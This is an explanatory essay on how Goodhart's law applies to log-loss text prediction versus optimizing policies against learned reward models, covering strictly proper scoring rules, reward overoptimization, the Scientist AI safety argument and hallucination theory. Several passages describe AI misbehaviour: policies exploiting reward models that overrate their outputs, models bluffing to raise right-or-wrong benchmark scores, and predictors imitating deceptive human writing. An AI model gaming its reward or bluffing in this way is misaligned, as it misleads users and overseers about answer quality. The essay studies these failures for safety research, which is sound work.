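# Which forms of Goodhart's law affect log-loss training and which affect optimization of a learned reward model

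## The two training objectives and the four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a broader definition, in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between the optimizer's goal and the proxy for it. The law applies fairly directly to machine learning because training a neural network means optimizing a number over many steps, and that number is usually a proxy for something else.

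Goodhart's law seems to apply differently to two kinds of language model training. In one, developers train a network to predict text. In the other, they train a network to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. There is direct evidence that training the answering network for longer, with a stronger optimizer, can make its answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large model as a stand-in for human raters and optimized answers against a smaller imitation of it. The large model's score for those answers rose at first and later fell. It is less clear what "worse" would mean for the network that predicts text, since a lower loss on the process that generates the text means more accurate probabilities.

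Some safety proposals depend on the difference. Bayesian prediction is central to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to build a system around a predictor that approximates the probabilities Bayes' rule gives for a prior and a fixed dataset. They contrast this approach with training on human feedback, which rewards outputs for their effect on evaluators. They do not regard ordinary text prediction as safe either, because a model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives.

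### Predicting text under log-loss

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The log-loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow it will", and the process that generates the text continues with "rain" 70 percent of the time and "snow" 30 percent. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 and "snow" 0.3 has a loss of 0.36 (in natural logarithms) when "rain" comes next and 1.20 when "snow" does, for an average of 0.61. A more confident model that gives "rain" 0.9 and "snow" 0.1 has losses of 0.11 and 2.30, and its average is 0.76. With 0.99 on "rain", the average is 1.39. The accurate forecast has a lower average loss than any other, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly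 proper.

Over a longer text the losses add up. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a software framework for training language models, gives the loss for fine-tuning on human demonstrations as

loss(φ) = −Σ log p_φ(x_i | instruction, x_<i)

where x_i is the i-th token, x_<i stands for the tokens before it and φ for the model's parameters. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this quantity is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the entire text. The parameters that minimize it are the ones under which the observed data would have been most probable. Statisticians have long fitted models this way under the name of maximum likelihood, and "minimizing log-loss" and "maximum-likelihood training" are two names for one procedure.

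The optimizer works only with a finite sample of text, while the developers want low loss on the data distribution, the process that produced the sample. Goodhart's law can therefore apply even here. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of it, in which the score on the sample is the proxy and performance on new data is the goal.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI's researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations for 16 passes through the data. Loss on held-out demonstrations showed that the models were overfitting after one pass, but the researchers continued because further passes still improved human ratings of the output. Further log-loss training can therefore make a model worse at predicting new demonstrations while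 making it better at writing answers that people like.

### Optimizing a learned reward

The other kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first fits a model to human preferences, then optimizes outputs against that model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the standard pipeline.

In the first stage, labelers compare responses to the same prompt and mark which one is better. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number r. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to the labelers' choices:

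P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The difference between two scores is therefore the log odds that a labeler picks one response over the other. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and chose the constant so that the human-written reference summaries had an average score of zero.

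Training the reward model minimizes −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. This is also log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, but the model now predicts a labeler's choice between two responses instead of the next token. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this step as maximum likelihood. RLHF therefore contains a predictor of human choices, and strict propriety guarantees the same things for it as for a predictor of text.

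InstructGPT's reward models seem to have been decent predictors by that standard. Its labelers agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Reward models trained on four of five groups of labelers predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4 percent accuracy and the left-out group's choices with 69.6 percent. The models therefore predicted a person's choice about as well as another person's choice did. These figures don't measure how a reward model behaves as an optimization target, which is how the second stage uses it.

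The simplest way to raise the score is best-of-n sampling. Developers draw n responses from a language model, score each one with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one, without changing any parameters. Researchers measure how far this moves the distribution of outputs from the original using the KL divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are equal. The standard formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. It gives 0.19 for the better of two responses, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and about 10 for the best of 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried.

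Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy, which is the model whose outputs the developers want to improve. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. Stiennon and colleagues used this total reward for a response y to a prompt x:

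R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π is the policy under training, π_SFT is the supervised model it began as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. They included it to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) expresses the same trade-off as maximizing the expected score while keeping the KL divergence below a limit K. In the paper's theoretical model, the limit worth using grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, so a large increase in data justifies only a small increase in optimization.

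The penalized objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The optimal policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. In the rain and snow example, if 70 percent of labelers prefer "rain" to "snow", a perfectly fitted reward model puts the two scores 0.85 apart. If the starting model gives the answers equal probability and β is 1, the optimal policy outputs "rain" 70 percent of the time, as a predictor would. If β is 0.1, the odds of "rain" over "snow" are about 4,800 to 1. With no penalty, the policy outputs "rain" every time.

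The example is artificial, but it shows how differently the two objectives respond to harder optimization. With enough data and a flexible enough model, optimizing log-loss harder brings the network closer to the 70–30 split, and once it matches the split, further optimization doesn't move it. Optimizing a reward harder, with a weaker penalty, moves the policy toward whichever response has the highest score, even if its lead is small or the reward model scored it highest by mistake.

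One network can also train on both objectives at once. OpenAI trained the main InstructGPT models on a reinforcement-learning objective with an added term that rewards high log-probability on pretraining text, because RLHF alone had made the models worse on some public language benchmarks.

### The four forms

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed that the law covers at least four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant gave them simple formal models. In these models, a regulator (their term for whoever does the optimizing) wants states of the world with a high value of some goal G. The regulator cannot act on G directly and has only a proxy M, so it admits only the states in which M exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold corresponds to stronger optimization.

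Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. In the model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. A state that clears a high threshold on M probably has a high G, but it probably also has positive noise, so G is lower than M would suggest. Height is a fair proxy for basketball ability, but Garrabrant points out that a random seven-footer in his twenties is probably not as good as the best player, whose height he gives as 6 feet 3. Within this model, selecting harder still raises the expected G, though by less than it raises M. That is why Garrabrant calls this form the most benign of the four, although it is also the hardest to avoid because it appears wherever proxy and goal are not exactly the same.

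Extremal Goodhart is worse, because selection carries the regulator into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. It has two subtypes. Under model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification, M = G + G′, where the error G′ is small in the region used to fit the proxy and large elsewhere. A driver who learns how braking distance grows between 20 and 30 miles an hour and extends the line to 70 will badly underestimate the distance, because it grows with the square of speed and the curve is hard to notice over a short range. Under a change in regime, the proxy may be right in the familiar region, but the world works differently past some point a, where the relationship changes from G = M + x to G = M + y. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to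 walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all.

Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator reaches into the system and changes something. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to do so:

- The regulator can intervene on a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Two school tests correlate partly because both draw on general test-taking skill. If a teacher drills that skill, scores may rise on both, but each test now says less about how a student will do on the other.
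- The regulator can intervene on an intermediary that lies between the goal and the metric. An infection raises body temperature, which raises the reading on a thermometer. A drug that brings down the fever gives a normal reading and may leave the infection as it was.
- The regulator can set the metric directly, as a teacher does who alters the grades in the register.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal. In one version, the agent knows which metric the regulator will use. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where X is unrelated to the regulator's goal G_R. The agent selects for M_A = G_A · X, which makes its own goal G_A coincide with X. When the regulator then selects for a high M_R, it partly selects for X, and so for the agent's goal too. For example, if a search engine ranks pages partly by keywords, a seller of dubious pills who knows this can fill a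 page with keywords so that the engine promotes the pills.

In another version, the regulator creates the problem by rewarding the agent for the metric, which adds M_R to the agent's existing goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India. The British offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

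### Selection, intervention and the second agent

Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection, in which the regulator picks among states without changing them. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and adversarial Goodhart requires another agent, who may act through any of the other three mechanisms. Garrabrant's test is that a problem is causal if it goes away when one samples a world in which the proxy happens to be high, instead of making the proxy high.

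An intervention can cause a Goodhart failure even when the model behind it is accurate. Suppose an engineer has an accurate model of wind speeds and builds windmills in the windiest valley. Choosing the valley does not change the wind, but the windmills slow the air, and enough of them will make the original measurements useless. Conversely, a regulator can be quite wrong about what causes what and still suffer only from the regressional and extremal forms, as long as the regulator only selects and does not intervene. Manheim and Garrabrant work through several such cases, including one where the regulator mistakes two effects of a common cause for cause and effect.

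Best-of-n is the simplest case of selection, since every candidate exists before the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning also counts as selection under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, although it resembles an intervention because it changes the policy. Their definition includes shifting probability toward preferred states, which is what the exponential formula for the optimal policy describes. Training changes how often the policy gives a response without changing how good that response is. Fitting a network to a fixed dataset is also selection, among settings of its parameters. Garrabrant's example of a problem without causal Goodhart is choosing an algorithm by its score on test inputs, because the choice doesn't affect how the algorithm performs.

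Selection therefore occurs under both objectives, and it cannot by itself explain why one would be more fragile than the other. A better candidate is who writes the text being scored. Under log-loss, people wrote the text before training began, and the optimizer can change only the probabilities the network assigns to it. When a policy trains against a reward model, the policy writes the text, so the optimizer can search for text that the reward model overrates. The forms of Goodhart's law that involve intervention or adversaries depend on facts that appear in neither formula, such as whether a forecast influences the event it forecasts or whether somebody gains by corrupting the data.

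The fitting of the reward model has its own row below because it shares its loss with text prediction and its purpose with RLHF.

| Objective | Goal | Proxy | Optimizer | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Low log-loss on the data distribution | Log-loss on the training sample | Gradient descent | The predictor's parameters |
| Fitting a reward model | Accurate probabilities for human choices | Log-loss on the comparisons collected | Gradient descent | The reward model's parameters |
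| Optimizing against the reward model | Outputs that are actually good | The reward model's score | Best-of-n or reinforcement learning | Outputs (reinforcement learning changes them through the policy's parameters) |

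## What a strictly proper scoring rule guarantees, and on what conditions

In the rain and snow example, the accurate forecast had a lower average log-loss than the other forecasts. A short proof shows that the same is true for any outcome and any true probabilities. The proof depends on several conditions, and most of the ways Goodhart's law can affect a predictor arise when training violates them.

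### The definition and the proof

A scoring rule takes a probability forecast and the outcome that occurred and returns a number, in this case a penalty. Write S(q, p) for the average penalty of a forecast q when outcomes follow the true distribution p. By the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give, the rule is proper if

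S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p)

for every p and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. The idea comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70 percent expects the lowest penalty from reporting 70 percent, and has no reason to shade the number in either direction. Training a network puts the data distribution in the place of the forecaster's belief.

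For log-loss, the average penalty splits into two parts:

S(q, p) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

= −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

= H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is. It doesn't depend on the forecast. The other part is the KL divergence from the truth to the forecast, and it is the only part that a better forecast can reduce. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y)/p(y) and summing over the outcomes that can occur gives

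−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] ≤ Σ [q(y) − p(y)] ≤ 0

The last step holds because the true probabilities sum to 1 and the forecast's sum to at most 1. Equality holds throughout only if q(y) = p(y) for every outcome, so the true distribution is the only forecast that minimizes expected loss.

The table shows the result for an event with a true probability of 0.7. Losses are in nats (natural log). The last column uses a different rule, in which a forecast's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better.

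| Reported probability | Expected log-loss | Part due to error (KL) | Expected probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.66 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.70 |

The alternative rule is improper. Its expected value for a report q is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which increases linearly with q. The best report is therefore 1, as it would be for any event more likely than not.

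The expected reward of a policy, Σ π(y) r(y), is linear in the probabilities it gives its outputs, so a policy optimized without a penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. This is fine if the scores are right, because a user who asks for the best answer doesn't want the second-best one 30 percent of the time. Expected log-loss is instead lowest at the true probabilities, because the logarithm makes each further cut of the same size in an outcome's probability raise the loss more than the last.

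The scoring rule must also be strictly proper. If it is only proper, no forecast beats the truth, but others can tie with it, and an optimizer could settle on any of them. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, discuss one such rule, the variogram score, which judges a joint forecast of several quantities by the differences between them. If a forecaster predicts temperatures in two cities and gets both 5 degrees too high, the difference between the cities is still right, so the forecast scores the same as an accurate one.

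A text predictor makes a separate forecast for each context, and the theorem extends to this case. Waghmare and Ziegel state that, under a strictly proper rule, the expected score is best only if the forecast matches the true distribution of the outcome in almost every context. "Almost every" means all contexts except a set with zero probability under the data distribution, where the theorem doesn't constrain the predictor's forecasts.

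### The conditions

The theorem describes the forecast that minimizes an expected loss. For a trained network to inherit the guarantee, six things have to be true:

- The average has to run over the true distribution, whereas training uses a sample. Suppose it rains on nine of ten recorded days although the true probability is 0.7, which happens about 12 percent of the time. A report of 0.9 then has a loss of 0.325 on the sample, against 0.441 for the accurate report, even though it is the worse forecast for future days. Picking the report with the lowest sample loss selects partly for luck, which is regressional Goodhart.
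- Some setting of the model's parameters has to reproduce the truth. Suppose it rains on 90 percent of winter days and 50 percent of summer days, and the two seasons are equally long. A model that cannot represent the season does best by reporting 0.7 all year, and it is wrong every day. Extremal Goodhart enters when someone relies on such a model in a region where the fit is poor.
- Training has to reach the global optimum. Stopping early means too little optimization of the proxy, so it isn't a Goodhart failure in itself. The errors that remain can lead to extremal Goodhart if a second optimizer then searches for outputs that the model overrates.
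- The forecast must not influence the outcome. The proof holds p fixed while q varies, but a published forecast of a bank run may help to cause one. Causal Goodhart enters here.
- The data have to be honest. If someone plants text in the training set, the lowest loss belongs to a distribution that includes the planted text. This is adversarial Goodhart.
- The scored variable has to be the one that the developers care about. A good forecast of what people write may be a poor forecast of what is true. Any gap between the two brings in regressional Goodhart at the least, and lower log-loss doesn't close it.

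More data reduces the sampling problem. Waghmare and Ziegel describe strict propriety as the counterpart, for a whole population, of an estimator that converges to the truth as its sample grows. A larger network reduces the problem of the true distribution lying outside the model class. Neither helps with planted text or with a forecast that changes its own outcome.

The choice of scoring rule also matters when the model is imperfect. Every strictly proper rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but different rules can rank two wrong forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Log-loss depends only on the probability assigned to what actually occurred. Alexander and colleagues mention a standard criticism of such rules, that they give no credit for high probabilities on nearby values. In text, a model gets no credit for assigning high probability to a close synonym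 of the next word. A perfect predictor loses nothing by this, but the rule affects which errors an imperfect one makes.

The same conditions apply to a reward model, which also trains under log-loss. The guarantee covers pairs of responses drawn the same way as the developers' comparisons. Once a policy starts to optimize against the reward model, its responses come from a different distribution, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The policy itself has no such guarantee even at the start, because expected reward doesn't score forecasts.

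### A unique optimum as a safety argument

If only one output is optimal, a system at the optimum cannot choose among outputs for their effects on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea to propose a system called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to give the probability of an answer to a question.

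Part of their motivation is Goodhart's law. A more capable optimizer is more likely to push a proxy past the point where it stops tracking the goal, so the risk grows with capability. They want a system for which more computation reduces the risk instead, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For any consistent question, the data and a prior (the probabilities given to theories before seeing the data) determine one correct probability.
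2. The training objective reaches its best value only if the network gives that probability for every question.
3. A network at the optimum therefore has only one possible answer to each question.
4. To steer events through its answers, a system would need some freedom to give one answer instead of another because of what the answer would bring about.
5. A network at the optimum has no such freedom, and more computation brings a trained network closer to the optimum.

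The argument that a unique optimum removes the freedom to choose an answer for its effects seems sound, but that answer can still be dishonest. Log-loss on ordinary text also has a unique optimum, the distribution of the text. People lie and pursue goals in their writing, so the uniquely correct continuation of a con man's letter is more of the con. Bengio and colleagues accept that even unbiased and well-calibrated prediction doesn't prevent deception. Whether the answer is honest depends on the target, which is why they want a system that separates the claim that someone wrote X from the claim that X is true.

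Some questions have more than one correct answer. A conditional probability is the probability of two events occurring together, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, both numbers are zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. The theorem leaves the same gap for contexts outside the data distribution. Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid this gap by ensuring that questions are consistent with what the system has learned. Self-fulfilling forecasts can also allow more than one correct answer, because several different forecasts may each come true if published.

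In the version from 2026, the target is a Bayesian posterior, which is the prior updated on a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues write it as Pₙ, where n is the number of observations, and require a training objective J with

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q

This requirement applies to whatever objective the developers use. The KL divergence from the target to the predictor, which is expected log-loss minus the target's entropy, has the same property on the questions that training covers.

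Sampling error affects a predictor differently when its target is a Bayesian posterior. With nine days of rain in the ten recorded days, maximum likelihood gives 0.9 as the probability of rain on the next day. A Bayesian who starts by treating every possible probability as equally likely gets (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83. The true probability is 0.7, so both estimates are too high, but the Bayesian's expected log loss on future days is 0.665, against 0.765 for maximum likelihood. A predictor trained to match the posterior also cannot overfit in the usual sense, because more training only moves it closer to 0.83.

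The sample still matters because it determines the posterior. Bengio and colleagues say that their approach turns the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem, and they treat the quality of the posterior as a separate question. For the posterior to approach the truth, they need to assume that the prior covers at least one correct causal model, which they regard as a mild assumption because a causal model can be any computer program. They also need to assume that the data, as they accumulate, become informative enough to reveal everything about the causal model that observation could reveal.

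### Training that stops short of the optimum

No real network reaches the optimum, as Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper. They describe two kinds of remaining error: a theory that is slightly wrong in its details, and a good theory that training never finds. They compare the search to that of a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, who can reason about where mountains are likely to be but cannot be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot.

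For errors of detail, they suggest putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities and using a stricter safety threshold when the interval is wide. This is reasonable, but it probably helps less with missing theories, because a network without the right theory may have no sign that its interval should be wide.

These errors matter more if something else optimizes against the predictor. The same paper warns that a model trained by maximum likelihood is sometimes overconfident, and that a policy optimized inside such a model can find "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality. The predictor's loss might be near its minimum when this happens.

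Some of the guarantee does survive near the optimum. For a yes-or-no event, the KL divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities:

KL(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)²

If a predictor's expected log loss is within ε nats of the minimum, the mean squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones is at most ε/2. For example, an excess loss of 0.01 nats limits the root-mean-square error to about 0.07.

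Relying on this bound has two problems. First, developers can measure the loss but usually not the excess, because they don't know the entropy. A loss of 0.65 could come from a perfect forecast of a rather unpredictable event, or from a forecast that is 0.04 nats worse than it could be. Second, the bound concerns an average over questions. Suppose the correct probability of some disaster is 0.5, the predictor gives it 0.01, and the question comes up once in a million cases. The error adds 1.6 nats to the expected loss when the question arises but only 0.0000016 nats to the average, so training puts very little pressure on the predictor to correct it.

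### Calibration without a global optimum

One useful property doesn't require a global optimum. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the cases in which it gives a probability of v, the event occurs in a fraction v of them. Suppose a predictor gives 0.9 on a set of days and it rains on 70 percent of them. Changing each 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the average log-loss on those days by 0.154 nats, which is the KL term for that error in the table. More generally, let c(v) be the actual frequency of the event in the cases where the predictor gives v. Replacing every v with c(v) lowers the expected loss by

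average of KL(c(v)‖v)

If no relabeling of a predictor's outputs would lower its expected loss, the predictor is calibrated, whatever else is wrong with it. If the best relabeling would lower the loss by at most ε, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is at most ε/2.

This condition is much weaker than global optimality. A relabeling depends only on the number the predictor already gives, so a large network can probably implement it with a small change to its parameters. If a relabeling could still lower the loss substantially, further training would probably find it. This gives us reason to expect calibration but doesn't prove it. Gradient descent may miss the change. The argument also concerns expected loss, so an overfitted network can be calibrated on its training sample but overconfident on new data.

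A policy's probabilities describe how often it will give each response, and optimizing a reward creates no comparable pressure for them to match the frequency of anything else. When 70 percent of labelers preferred "rain", the policy with a weak penalty produced it almost every time, and moving its odds back toward 70–30 would lower its objective.

Calibration answers part of the objection to the Scientist AI argument, but it doesn't restore uniqueness. In the example with two seasons, a model that reports 0.7 every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that reports 0.9 in winter and 0.5 in summer. The seasonal forecast has a lower average loss (0.509 instead of 0.611), but calibration alone doesn't favor it. A predictor could give sharp forecasts on some questions and vague ones on others and stay calibrated throughout. Near the optimum, it has less room to be vague on common questions,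 because that would add a lot to its average loss. It still has much room to be vague on rare questions, some of which matter for safety.

### Bounding the danger before the optimum

In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues try to address unfinished training directly. They assume a guardrail that withholds any answer if releasing it is predicted to raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise those odds more than is acceptable, compared with never answering.

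They then sort all possible predictors into bands with similar loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one in a million predictors in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

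The inequality is simple algebra, so the question is whether C and R are small. R may be small because a serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way, and few patterns of error are coordinated like that. C may be small because training never selects a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

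The bound also leaves out harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computation, the kind that stopping short of the optimum most obviously produces. The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the bound. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, then the trained system becomes safe in the limit. But the paper assumes convergence on the questions asked in deployment and doesn't prove it. Even if that assumption holds, developers can't use the limit result to tell whether a particular network has trained for long enough.

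A more practical measure for rare questions is to make them more common in training. Bengio and colleagues require the objective to give questions about harm a minimum weight. If the objective is excess log-loss and these questions have a weight of 1 percent, a total excess of 0.001 nats allows an average excess of up to 0.1 nats on them, which still permits a typical error of about 0.22 in the probability of harm. To limit that error to 0.05, training would have to get within about 0.00005 nats of the optimum.

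## Whether matching the data is what we want

Suppose training succeeds completely, so a predictor gives every continuation the same probability as the data distribution does. There are two views about whether Goodhart's law can still affect this predictor.

One view is that Goodhart's law can't affect log-loss training. On this view, the goal is to match the data distribution, which also minimizes expected log-loss, so the proxy and the goal have the same optimum. Bengio and colleagues take this view of their own training objective in their 2025 case for Scientist AI, because that objective has a unique optimum.

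The other view is that the gap between the proxy and the goal has moved from the loss to the choice of data and of the variable to predict. Developers usually train language models to produce true statements or useful answers, not to learn the distribution of web text, which records what people happened to write.

The two views are compatible because they concern different goals. The size of the second gap matters in practice, as does whether more training closes it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates this gap with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna". But if a model generates such sentences without information about what people had for lunch, nearly all of them will be false. The same network can be used both to predict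 text and to generate it, and pretraining optimizes it for prediction.

### Why a calibrated predictor of text produces falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai and Vempala argue that hallucinations would occur even if every training sentence were true. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate last Tuesday, which a model cannot work out from other facts.

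Take a million posts, each reporting one true fact about someone's lunch, and suppose that 200,000 of these facts appear exactly once.

1. The sample misses some true facts. The Good–Turing estimate, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, says that the probability of the next post reporting a new fact is about the fraction of posts whose fact appears only once. Here it is 20 percent.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to statements that it has never seen. If it only repeated its training posts, it would give zero probability to something that happens a fifth of the time.
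3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true. If there are a million equally plausible falsehoods for every true fact, nearly all of the 20 percent goes to falsehoods.
4. When the model writes its own posts, about 20 percent of them are false.

Calibration here applies to facts instead of tokens. Among the statements that the model gives a certain probability, the average probability under the data distribution has to be the same. The formal result holds for at least 99 percent of training sets:

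rate of falsehoods ≥ (facts seen once)/n − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

In the example, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model must produce falsehoods at least 19.3 percent of the time. The proof assumes that documents are independent and that the training data make no unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

The result doesn't cover everything people call hallucination. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references to books and articles, which usually appear many times in a large dataset. Those errors need another explanation, such as the network being too small to store every title.

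Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to other kinds of error. They divide plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then turn the language model into a classifier that has to separate valid strings from errors. Half of its test cases come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a string if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The result is

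error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the accepted strings and the probability that the training distribution gives them.

The proof of the inequality adds two lower bounds on the probability the model gives to errors. If the classifier accepts some fraction of the errors, the model gives each of them more than 1/|E|, so together they have at least that fraction of its probability. If the classifier rejects some fraction of valid text, a calibrated model gives the rejected strings, valid or not, a total probability equal to that fraction. Each rejected string has at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and errors account for the rest. The factor of 2 appears because valid text and errors each make up half of the test.

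For example, suppose the training data don't contain a person's birthday. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date probability 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. The classifier misclassifies all the valid cases and none of the errors, so its misclassification rate is one half. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 percent.

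A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text poorly. If one in ten answers in the training text is "I don't know", δ is 0.9 and the bound no longer implies any errors. Log-loss training discourages such a model. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted strings by a factor s, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ, so whenever δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss. This resembles the earlier argument that relabeling a miscalibrated predictor's outputs lowers its loss, and here too training may not find the improvement.

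### What hallucination implies for the two views

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that exactly matched an error-free training distribution would make no errors. The falsehoods in these examples come from too little data, which fits the view that log-loss has no proxy gap at its optimum.

The model's forecast in the birthday example is also correct, since 1/365 is the right probability for each date when the model has no information about the birthday. The falsehood appears when a program draws one date from the forecast and presents it as an answer. Drawing at random is a reasonable way to imitate varied text, but a poor way to answer a question with one correct answer. I would not count this as Goodhart's law acting on log-loss, because the error comes from the developers using a forecast as if it were an assertion.

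The view that the gap has moved does seem correct for false statements in the training text. If 30 percent of the people who write about some question repeat a misconception, a perfect predictor of their text also repeats it 30 percent of the time, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. Kalai and colleagues list such errors under "garbage in, garbage out" and note that later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

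Later training can also reduce hallucination by giving up some calibration. A system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would not hallucinate, so Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, the models that pretraining produces. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterward.

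But optimizing a score can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while admitting ignorance scores zero. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c then expects

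c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if c is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Under right-or-wrong grading, hallucination is a fairly clear case of Goodhart's law, because the benchmark score goes up when a model bluffs.

### Lower loss and worse later performance

Developers also use pretrained networks as starting points for further training, and a network with lower loss isn't always a better starting point. During InstructGPT's training on demonstrations, human ratings improved while the loss on held-out data got worse. Two later papers report cases where the loss improved but performance after further training got worse.

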